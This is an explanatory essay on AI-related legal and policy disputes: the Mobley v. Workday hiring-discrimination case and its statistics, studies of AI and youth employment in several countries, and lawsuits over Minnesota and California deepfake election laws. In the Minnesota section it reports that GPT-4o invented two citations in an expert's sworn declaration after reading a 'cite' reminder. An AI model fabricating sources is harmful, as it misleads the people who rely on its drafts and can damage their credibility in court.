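In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), dated January 14, Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. Workday had given them a list of its customers in October 2025, but they had not subpoenaed anyone outside the case. They also appeared to have left whole volumes of documents unread for months. Lin cancelled the deadline for their motion to represent a wider class, which was two days away. She told them to explain the delay and suggested that they might bring in more lawyers.

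On March 6 Lin rejected two arguments from Workday that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over disparate impact, HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have said it does not. Workday pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants. It also challenged an earlier California decision that Lin had relied on, saying it had deferred to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces these laws, and that the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on unclear statutes in 2024. Lin dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but gave the plaintiffs until March 27 to amend them. She also refused to strike allegations about recruitment, promotion and retention, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid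 to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026).

Workday asked to appeal the age question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. Judge Lin refused because an appeal in the middle of the case would not move it forward, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on July 6. The question can still be appealed after a final judgment. If the Ninth Circuit then agrees with the other two appeals courts, the age claims of all 15,000 people will fail, however good their evidence is.

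In a more immediate setback for the plaintiffs, a federal judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, Law360 reported on June 1. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. The ruling limits Workday too, because a party generally can't keep evidence privileged and also rely on it at trial.

On June 22 Lin allowed the repaired California claims to proceed. Workday had argued that California law should not govern, for example, a Texan's application to a Texas employer. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin looked instead at where the alleged discrimination took place. The plaintiffs said Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, and she held that the company would be directly liable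 for its own conduct there. If that holds up, one state's law could apply to hiring software used across the country.

Plaintiff Jill Hughes's amended disability claim also survived. She alleges that software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Lin threw out a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because she had never given the plaintiffs permission to add them.

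### How disparate impact is proved

The plaintiff must first identify a specific practice, which in older cases might be a height requirement or a written test and here is screening by Workday's AI. A statistician then chooses whom to compare. The right pool is usually everyone screened, since people who never applied cannot show how the screening treats applicants. The statistician then calculates what share of each group passed.

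Suppose the software screens 1,000 applicants under forty and 1,000 who are forty or over, and passes 300 of the younger group and 200 of the older. The selection rates are 30 percent and 20 percent, and the lower rate divided by the higher is 0.67. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic origin but not age, so the four-fifths figure is only a borrowed rule of thumb in an age case.

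The ratio ignores how many people were involved. If 3 of 10 younger applicants passed and 2 of 10 older ones, it would still be 0.67, though one decision could have erased the gap. Statisticians therefore also ask how easily chance could have produced the difference. If age made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's pass rate would be 500 out of 2,000, or 25 percent. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such groups typically varies by chance, is then

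√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.019.

The actual gap is 0.10, about five standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in four million tries. Courts have often treated two or three standard errors as enough to rule out chance. With ten people in each group, the same gap would be only half a standard error.

The ratio is more useful than a significance test when the groups are very large. If a million applicants from each age group applied, pass rates of 30 percent and 29.8 percent would differ by about three standard errors, but their ratio would be 0.99. An expert with data on the scale of Workday's could therefore find a statistically significant difference that is too small for any applicant to notice.

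If the plaintiff proves a disparity and its cause, the employer can still defend the practice. Under Title VII, it must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for instance with evidence that people who score higher do better work. The plaintiff can respond by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve it as well. With software, that might be the same model retrained without graduation years. Employers have an easier defense under the age law. They need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and they don't have to prove that no fairer method existed.

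### What the numbers leave open

Five standard errors all but rule out chance, but they do not show that the software caused the gap or that the two groups were equally qualified. An expert for the defense would probably start by asking which jobs people applied for. Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the example were applying for two kinds of job:

| | Younger: applied | Younger: passed | Older: applied | Older: passed | Pass rate, both groups |
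|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 600 | 240 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Job B | 400 | 60 | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 200 | |

The totals are the same as before, but within each job older and younger applicants pass at the same rate. The whole gap arises because a larger share of the older applicants applied for the job that is harder to get. The defense could make similar arguments about skills, experience or location.

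An expert for the plaintiffs would compare people applying for the same job and might still find a gap. The expert would also object if the defense adjusted for too much. For example, comparing only applicants with the same Candidate Skills Match grade could hide a disparity, because the plaintiffs say the grade itself is biased.

Lin addressed part of this dispute in 2025, writing that differences between employers do not defeat a case if statistics can show the overall effect of a single policy. She added that Mobley might have trouble proving disparate impact at trial if the data mixed qualified and unqualified applicants.

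### The dispute over the evidence

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes based on race, sex, age and disability. They argued that Workday runs the same screening system for all its customers, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether it discriminates. Workday filed its answer and a motion to break up the age collective on November 10.

Workday said the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age, because the data the two sides had exchanged did not include applicants' ages, and had declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is describing the report correctly, nobody on Mobley's side has yet done the calculation above for the group that 15,000 people joined. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could often stand in for age, so the plaintiffs might still be able to do it, but the defense could challenge an estimate made that way.

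Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the great majority of those who joined. The plaintiffs' sworn statements covered 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says they describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications fail whatever method an employer uses. But it does show that rejections alone prove little, and the plaintiffs have the burden of proof. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) also reports Workday's claim that most of its customers never used Candidate Skills Match.

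These are one side's arguments, and Lin has not ruled on them. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Experiments with invented applicants

Outside court, researchers can avoid the missing-data problem by writing the applications themselves. In an audit study, they send in resumes that are identical except for one detail, such as the name, so any difference in treatment must come from that detail.

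Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three language models that rank documents by how well they match a text. They put names associated with Black and White men and women on more than 500 real resumes and matched the resumes to more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favored White-associated names in 85.1 percent of the tests and women's names in only 11.1 percent. These percentages are shares of statistical tests, so they don't measure how many applicants would lose a job.

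In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several chatbot-style models score about 361,000 resumes with randomly assigned identities. Black men again scored lower than comparable candidates, but this time women scored higher than men. The researchers estimated that the differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

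Both studies found that a name alone can change a score, but they differed on which sex benefits. The direction of bias seems to depend on the model and the task, so a result for one product doesn't reliably predict the result for another. Neither study tested Workday's software or looked at age. In 2024 Lin accepted academic work on biased algorithms as support for the claim that Mobley's allegations were plausible. At trial an expert could use studies like these to explain how screening software can discriminate, but would need separate evidence that Workday's did.

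### Legislators and federal agencies

A witness at a legislative hearing can discuss a problem in general terms. On February 5, 2020, former EEOC chair Jenny Yang, law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, and employment lawyers Peter Romer-Friedman and Esther Lander testified about hiring algorithms before a House subcommittee on civil rights. Yang proposed a bill of rights for workers affected by algorithmic decisions. She did not need to name an employer that had broken the law or calculate pass rates, because Congress was considering what the rules should be.

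Untested allegations can reach legislators in a similar way. The Wisconsin legislature's files include an article about Mobley's case, *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*, which describes the EEOC's argument that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

Colorado's Senate Bill 205, passed in 2024, originally required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Employers had to assess the effects of their systems and tell applicants about the systems, with exceptions for some small businesses. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law. After businesses objected, legislators voted in August 2025 to postpone its start from February to June 30, 2026, which gave them time to reconsider its terms.

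The federal government has moved away from disparate impact. The EEOC supported Mobley with a brief in 2024, but in January 2025 it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. That April, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the April order, the EEOC had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI.

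None of this changed the statutes. Chang points out that the text of Title VII is the same and that private plaintiffs can still sue under it. But they have to pay for experts and data themselves. According to Hoff's summary in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026), Mobley and the other plaintiffs said in their September motion that individual lawsuits would be unrealistic because the case is so expensive and complex. If Lin grants Workday's motion to break up the age collective, the 15,000 people who joined could still sue individually.

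## Job displacement: forecasts and employment data before legislators

Derek Mobley can sue because the law forbids employers to reject him for his age or race, but a company may legally stop hiring junior accountants because software now does their work. A graduate who would have got one of those jobs will probably never know it existed. People who fear this kind of loss mostly take their case to legislatures, where they compete for attention with executives who predict it and economists who try to measure it.

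### The forecasts

The best-known prediction was made outside Congress. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He based these figures on his own judgment, not a published model. The head of an AI company knows more than outsiders about what the next systems can do, but does not necessarily know how fast other businesses, such as insurers, will reorganize to use them. His warning also serves as advertising for Anthropic, because it implies that AI products can do much of the work of office staff.

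In October 2025, the minority staff of the Senate's labor committee, working for Bernie Sanders, published a larger estimate, that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They had used ChatGPT to estimate the share of each occupation that AI could take over. Because this was a Senate report, the method didn't have to meet Rule 702, the federal courts' standard for expert testimony.

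Some legislators treat large job losses as certain. Fox Business' *Lawmakers debate AI's impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow* quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, as saying there would be a lot of job displacement and that this "is something we know to be true." According to CoStar News' *Fed's Warsh dismisses fears of AI-driven employment collapse* (2026), Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh, appearing as a witness in July, answered legislators' predictions of widespread job destruction with his own forecast that AI would create more opportunities than it displaces.

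### Three hearings in the summer of 2026

The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses for its June 11 hearing, none of them workers: Mike Flynn of a technology trade group, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute.

*The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) draws on published research, including randomized trials, natural experiments and large surveys, in fields from customer support to legal analysis. A randomized trial can establish how much faster someone works with AI, but not how many people the employer will want afterwards, because faster work may bring in more customers or leave less for each employee to do.

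West was more worried about the industry's finances. According to the AI Now Institute's (2026) summary of her testimony, she described the risks that AI companies pose to the economy whether or not there is a bubble. If investment in AI collapsed, many people could lose their jobs even though no software had replaced them. The hearing also covered chip exports to China and the cost of living. PBS's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that, the day before the hearing, Anthropic had announced an initial $200 million to research AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

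Tony Barlow, a vice president of a Communications Workers of America local, represented workers on July 24 at a House committee hearing in Augusta, Georgia, on how AI is "creating opportunities." He appeared with a company founder, a farmer and a professor, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Building an AI-Ready America* (2026). NABET-CWA's *CWA Local Vice President Gives Powerful Testimony in Congressional AI Hearing* reports his statement that most workers felt AI tools had sped up their work, increased monitoring and stress, and done nothing for customer service. He was describing jobs getting worse, which employment statistics do not record, more than jobs being lost.

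Carlos Aramayo, president of a hotel workers' local, made the claim about lost jobs at another Senate hearing. According to MeriTalk, he said hotels were eliminating "entire job classifications," including front desk workers and phone operators, and replacing them with machines. Aramayo could say which jobs had gone, but estimating how many would have survived without AI would require comparing these hotels with similar ones that had not bought the software. Both men spoke as union officials for their members, so much of what they said was secondhand.

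The hearing most directly about employment data took place on July 29, before a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). One of the four witnesses, Justin Heck (2026), who leads research at the nonprofit Opportunity@Work, told senators that the debate over whether AI automates jobs had neglected career pathways, the routes by which people move from one job to a better one. In *AI and the American Workforce*, the economist Liya Palagashvili (2026) of the Mercatus Center said that the evidence did not yet show broad employment loss from AI. She cited a survey in which about 95 percent of firms using AI reported no change in total employment. Of these firms, 44 percent used AI to help workers with their tasks, 10 percent to replace tasks and 11 percent to create new ones.

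Palagashvili made an exception for people aged 22 to 25 entering occupations where AI can do much of the work. She said the evidence for this group was the most worrying, but that it had not established AI as the main cause. Two weeks later, a research team she had cited published new figures.

### What 19 percent means

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. The ratings came largely from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, and the researchers checked them against records of what people ask Claude to do.

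Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The 19 percent is a shortfall against a comparison group and does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Across all occupations, employment of this age group fell by only 1.9 percent, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss them more often than before. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

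### Separating AI from everything else

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. When borrowing is expensive, companies tend to put off hiring, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the pattern as soon as the Stanford team published the first version of its paper in 2025. Palagashvili pointed out that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was available.

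If interest rates explained the gap, it should shrink when we compare occupations that are about equally sensitive to rates but differ in exposure to AI. In the Stanford data, which for this test go back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 17.9 percentage points worse than in the least exposed fifth, and 17.8 points worse after adjusting for interest rates. This suggests that rates don't explain the gap, but the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to office work in 2022. Leaving out technology companies or computer occupations did not remove the gap either.

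Adjusting for education shrinks the gap much more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halved to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brought it to 8 points, with a margin of error from roughly minus 19 to plus 3, so these data alone can't rule out zero. Whether to adjust for education is debatable. If employers hired fewer graduates because the pandemic had damaged their training, the adjustment removes an effect that AI didn't cause. But AI is good at what colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

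Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on other occupations by mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. A return to normal could explain the first 13 points of that loss, which had occurred by late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, but not the 17 points lost since then.

The strongest evidence that AI caused the decline is that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly have Claude do a task for them, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly use it as an aid. Interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. However, the gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP payroll data, and the survey's margin of error included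 zero. The ADP sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country.

AI probably explains some of the shortfall, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured its causal effect. A senator who tells constituents that young people have lost 19 percent of their jobs to AI is claiming more than the researchers do.

Palagashvili also told the senators that payroll records don't include people who work for themselves. In her research, business applications without signs of planned hiring rose 26.8 percent in AI-exposed sectors from early 2024 to early 2026, and fell 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade. Perhaps some people now use AI to work alone instead of joining a firm. But construction is an awkward comparison because it is among the industries hurt most by high interest rates. It also seems unlikely that many 22-year-olds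 who can't find a first job are becoming self-employed consultants.

### Why France and Canada look different

The Banque de France and researchers at the business school HEC Paris published a similar study on October 8, 2026. From November 2022 to March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap was 20.8 percentage points for this age group and 3.8 for workers over 50. Hires of all kinds also fell 22.1 percent in the exposed occupations, so employers had not simply switched to temporary contracts. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts over a year.

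Permanent contracts also ended 23 percent less often among young people in the exposed occupations. More of them kept their jobs, so the 28 percent fall in hires does not mean that the number of jobs fell by 28 percent. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) adds that French rules on ending permanent contracts may encourage firms to cut hiring instead of dismissing people.

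The French team also compared some 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which reported using AI intensively in early 2026. Hiring of young people had followed a worse trend at these firms than at the others, but total employment had not fallen significantly by comparison. This approach measures AI use more directly than a ranking of occupations does. But the survey measured it only in 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so firms may have adopted AI heavily because they were already short of junior staff. The effect of remote work is also difficult to separate from that of AI. The researchers suggest that remote work pushed companies to write down their procedures, which made the tasks easier to automate.

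Statistics Canada, using labor force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026, found no broad evidence in November that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young people's hiring rate fell, but it fell more in the jobs least exposed to AI. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* gives the figures in the last column:

| | United States | France | Canada |
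|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Measure | Number employed | Number of permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| More exposed jobs | down 11% | down 28.3% | 3.2% to 3.0% |
| Less exposed jobs | up 10% | down 7.5% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The three studies measured different things. The Canadian age band includes 15-year-olds with summer jobs, who can obscure a change among new graduates. The Canadian researchers also separated jobs in which AI might replace people from those in which it mainly helps, whereas the American and French headline figures are based on ranking occupations by exposure alone. Canada also had its own troubles in this period, including American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Canadian study, said it was hard to tell how AI fits in with so much else going on.

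Mehdi's discussion of programmers illustrates why a fall in hiring is hard to attribute to AI. Hiring rates in coding-intensive jobs were above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, then fell from 2.5 percent in 2022 to 1.9 percent in 2026. The later decline looks like an effect of AI, but firms may instead be correcting for having hired too many people around 2020 and 2021.

This evidence does not rule out an effect on young Canadians. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* also finds little sign of a large effect, but reports hints that some people have more trouble finding work in the most exposed occupations.

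### An injury without a claim

Someone who loses a job to software would have little trouble showing standing in federal court, but the employer has usually broken no law. Most American employees work "at will," meaning that either side can end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, and the law does not forbid replacing a person with a machine. In a negligence claim, the worker could show damage and perhaps causation, but the employer had no duty to keep the worker on.

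A union contract may still restrict automation, and an employer who uses a layoff to get rid of older or Black workers can face a discrimination claim. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires companies with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, but it doesn't prevent the layoffs. Workers who don't get notice can sue for back pay. Laid-off workers may also qualify for unemployment benefits.

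Even this does not help the people represented in the 19 percent. A company that leaves a vacancy unfilled has not laid anyone off, and economists who count the missing jobs cannot identify who would have held them.

### Bills that would make companies report

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill. The count of unfilled positions matters most if the Stanford and French researchers are right that companies are adjusting to AI through hiring. The Senate referred the bill to the HELP committee.

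Reports of AI-related layoffs would depend on companies' own accounts of why they cut staff. In March 2025 New York State added a question to its layoff notices asking whether automation was a reason, and no employer ticked the box in the first few months. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, or employers may have wanted to avoid bad publicity. Other companies have an incentive to blame AI, since investors may prefer that explanation to weak sales. Penalties could discourage lying, but an honest manager may not know whether a team shrank because of AI, interest rates or a bad year.

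The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would instead add questions about AI to government surveys of households and businesses, and give AI companies a voluntary way to share data on how customers use their products. Palagashvili supported it on July 29 but wanted Congress to go further and link firms' answers to administrative records of hiring, departures and pay. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with those that don't, without asking managers to guess what caused changes in employment. She also warned that survey results depend heavily on how questions are worded. When the Census Bureau began asking in November 2025 whether firms used AI in any business function, rather than in producing goods or services, the share saying yes rose from 10 to 17 percent.

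Neither bill was law when she testified. Barlow's union backs two others: the No Robot Bosses Act, which would restrict employers' reliance on automated decisions about workers, and the Keep Call Centers in America Act. They would regulate how companies use AI but would not give laid-off workers a general right to keep their jobs.

### Dismissals before Chinese tribunals

In China, employers need a legal ground for dismissal, so the question that American courts rarely reach is central to the case. One permitted ground is a "major change in objective circumstances" that makes the contract impossible to carry out. An employer relying on this ground must first have tried to agree on new terms with the worker.

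In December 2025 the Beijing labor authorities published the case of a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand until his company automated the work and dismissed him. The company argued that AI was a change in circumstances that justified the dismissal. The arbitrators disagreed because the company had chosen to adopt the technology. Unlike an earthquake or a change in the law, buying software is a business decision, and the employer cannot simply pass the consequences to the employee.

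The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court reached a similar result in a case it publicized in spring 2026. A technology company had told a quality-assurance supervisor surnamed Zhou that AI could do his work, offered him a lower position with a pay cut of about 40 percent, and dismissed him when he refused. The court held the dismissal unlawful.

Chinese companies may still automate, but under these decisions they must offer a reasonable alternative or pay for an unlawful dismissal. The decisions do not bind other Chinese courts. Neither case involved a hiring freeze, so Chinese graduates who can't find work are in much the same position as American ones.

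### How much is still a forecast

Job loss from AI belongs among near-term harms because some of it has probably happened. Amodei's claim of 10 or 20 percent unemployment is much larger than anything in the data. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused their entire shortfall and none of them found other work, the missing jobs would be only about 1 percent of the sample's employment. Unemployment as high as Amodei claims would require AI to keep improving, companies to adopt it quickly, older workers to lose their protection, and new jobs not to make up for the old ones.

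Irish officials face the same gap between employment data and forecasts. The Journal's *AI is 'likely' behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland* reports that a government expert group thought AI was probably responsible for part of the slowdown in youth employment but found it "too early to be definitive" about significant job losses. Four months earlier, a research institute had estimated that AI could displace 7 percent of Irish jobs in the short to medium term.

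At the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyer objected to Stuart Russell's predictions about jobs. Predictions of extinction go much further beyond the evidence. Some researchers connect the two by treating the loss of paid work as one way people might gradually lose influence over their future. But economists can check a forecast about jobs before its period ends. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until May 2030, and governments will publish employment figures throughout.

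## Misinformation: the challenges to deepfake election laws in Minnesota and California

American law rarely helps someone who loses a job to software, but several states have passed laws against faked videos of politicians. Derek Mobley has to prove that software harmed him, but when people challenge a law that restricts political speech, the state has to prove that the speech does harm and that no milder measure would prevent it. Minnesota and California both relied on experts to do this, and one of Minnesota's experts cited research that did not exist.

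### The Harris parody and the three laws

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as Mr Reagan, published a mock campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris. In it, an AI-generated copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Kohls labeled the video as parody. Elon Musk then shared it on X without mentioning the parody or the AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video. On September 17 he signed two laws against election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people), and Kohls sued minutes later.

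One of the laws, Assembly Bill 2839, applied to people who posted audio or video that someone had deliberately created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for a genuine recording. The material also had to be "reasonably likely" to cause certain harms, such as hurting a candidate's electoral prospects. Anyone who received it could sue for damages, even if the person they sued had only reposted it. Satirists could escape liability by adding a prominent disclaimer. The other law, Assembly Bill 2655, applied to large online platforms. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explains that the platforms would have had to block similar material about candidates.

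Minnesota passed a criminal law on election deepfakes in 2023, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) gives its text. The law bans spreading a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person depicted, to injure a candidate or influence the result. It applies only to people who know, or have reason to know, that the recording is fake. In 2024, legislators extended the ban to the periods before party conventions and during absentee voting. They also made state and local candidates who break the law forfeit their nomination or office.

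Kohls sued Minnesota on September 27, 2024, with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabeled version of the video. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert and the platforms X and Rumble also brought challenges in California. Kohls, who earns his living from his videos, argued that the laws threatened him with punishment and would deter others from sharing his work.

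### What the state has to prove

The First Amendment protects much false speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because the law did not require that the lie hurt anyone. Defamation and fraud are exceptions, which usually involve an injury such as a damaged reputation or lost money.

If a law restricts political speech because of its content, courts apply "strict scrutiny." The state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is the least restrictive way to act on it. Expert testimony that deepfakes are bad for public debate helps only with the first requirement. To meet the second, the state must also explain why "counterspeech," such as fact-checks, labels and the candidate's own reply, would fail.

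### Hancock's invented sources

Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, submitted written declarations from two professors who study misinformation, Jeff Hancock of Stanford and Jevin West of the University of Washington. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), both concluded that counterspeech was not enough to deal with deepfakes.

Kohls's lawyers then noticed that an article Hancock cited did not seem to exist. Hancock checked and admitted that two of the articles cited in his declaration did not exist and that he had given the wrong authors for a third. He had drafted the document with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In a second declaration, he explained that he had typed "cite" in his notes as a reminder to add references. The model apparently treated it as a request and invented some. Hancock did not catch them, and he signed the original declaration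 under penalty of perjury.

Twenty-six days after the deadline, Ellison asked to file a corrected version. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) opposed the request in a brief, calling Hancock's explanation "self-refuting" because he also claimed to have edited the declaration extensively.

On January 10, 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to consider either version of Hancock's declaration. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, she accepted that he had made an innocent mistake and that his claims might still be right, but held that the fake citations "shatter" his credibility. She remarked on "the irony" of an expert on AI misinformation falling for it. It troubled her that Hancock normally ran the citations in his academic articles through reference software but had not done so for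 a sworn document. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

Provinzino kept West's declaration. Kohls and Franson had asked for a full reliability review under Rule 702, but she applied a looser test because they were seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before hearing all the evidence. She found that West could educate the court about deepfakes in general terms. The plaintiffs also said that in a 2020 book he had dismissed the regulation of misinformation. Provinzino found that they had quoted the book selectively, leaving out a passage in the same paragraph on why regulation might be justified.

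Unlike Stuart Russell, who would not vouch for other people's probability estimates in the Musk trial, Hancock vouched even for claims whose supporting articles did not exist.

The exclusion left Minnesota with one expert instead of two. It did not affect the result, because on the same day Provinzino denied the injunction for reasons unrelated to whether deepfakes threaten elections. The exclusion applies only to that motion, so Ellison can probably submit new expert evidence if the case reaches a full hearing.

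### Why Minnesota's law is still in force

Judge Provinzino found that Kohls had no standing because the Minnesota law covers only deepfakes that a reasonable person would believe are real, and he labels his videos as parody. Franson did have standing because she had reposted the Harris video without a label. But she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the judge thought someone who needed urgent protection would have sued sooner.

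The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld this decision on February 9, 2026. Kohls had also argued that the law would discourage other people from sharing his videos. The judges said he had offered no evidence of this and noted that users had shared the Harris video more than 240,000 times. They declined to give "guidance" on whether the law violates the First Amendment.

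The Eighth Circuit later refused to rehear the appeal. The case is now on hold while the court decides whether to coordinate it with a similar lawsuit by X Corp., Musk's social media company. That suit has also had trouble with standing. X argued that the Minnesota law is overridden by Section 230, the 1996 federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Provinzino rejected that claim in December 2025 because X had not shown that it faced enforcement (Bloomberg Law, *X's Preemption Claim on Minnesota Political Deepfakes Law Fails*). She left X's First Amendment claim undecided (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X amended its complaint, and Ellison asked the judge in September to dismiss that version too (Rothauser, 2026, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

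More than two years after Kohls sued, no court has ruled on whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. The standing rule that would stop someone from suing over a distant AI disaster has hindered plaintiffs here who fear a prosecution that has not happened.

### How the California laws fell

Judge John Mendez, of the federal court in Sacramento, ruled against Assembly Bill 2655 on August 5, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) gives one ground, that the law violates Section 230, a federal statute that overrides it. Proof that deepfakes swing elections would not have saved the law on this ground. Courthouse News reports that Mendez saw no need to decide the First Amendment arguments and that his ruling protected only X and Rumble. California covered Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert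 in a separate agreement, the *Joint Stipulation Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025).

The evidence did matter for Assembly Bill 2839. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, decided on August 29, 2025, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California first decided that strict scrutiny applied. The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and it treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than ordinary people. It also went beyond defamation and fraud, because a stranger could sue even if nobody had been harmed.

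Mendez accepted California's argument that political deepfakes endanger elections and that the state had a compelling interest in dealing with them. The state's expert testified that deepfakes can confuse people into not voting and can weaken trust in elections. The legislature had also cited robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the 2024 primary.

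California lost on the question of whether counterspeech could remedy the harm from deepfakes. Its expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for the government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert replied that Community Notes, X's system of corrections by users, and the chatbot Grok were already labeling false content on a large scale. Wide use of these tools doesn't show that corrections reach most viewers in time. Musk's companies own both tools, and Musk had shared the Harris video without its label. But California had the burden of proving that counterspeech would fail, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that it would.

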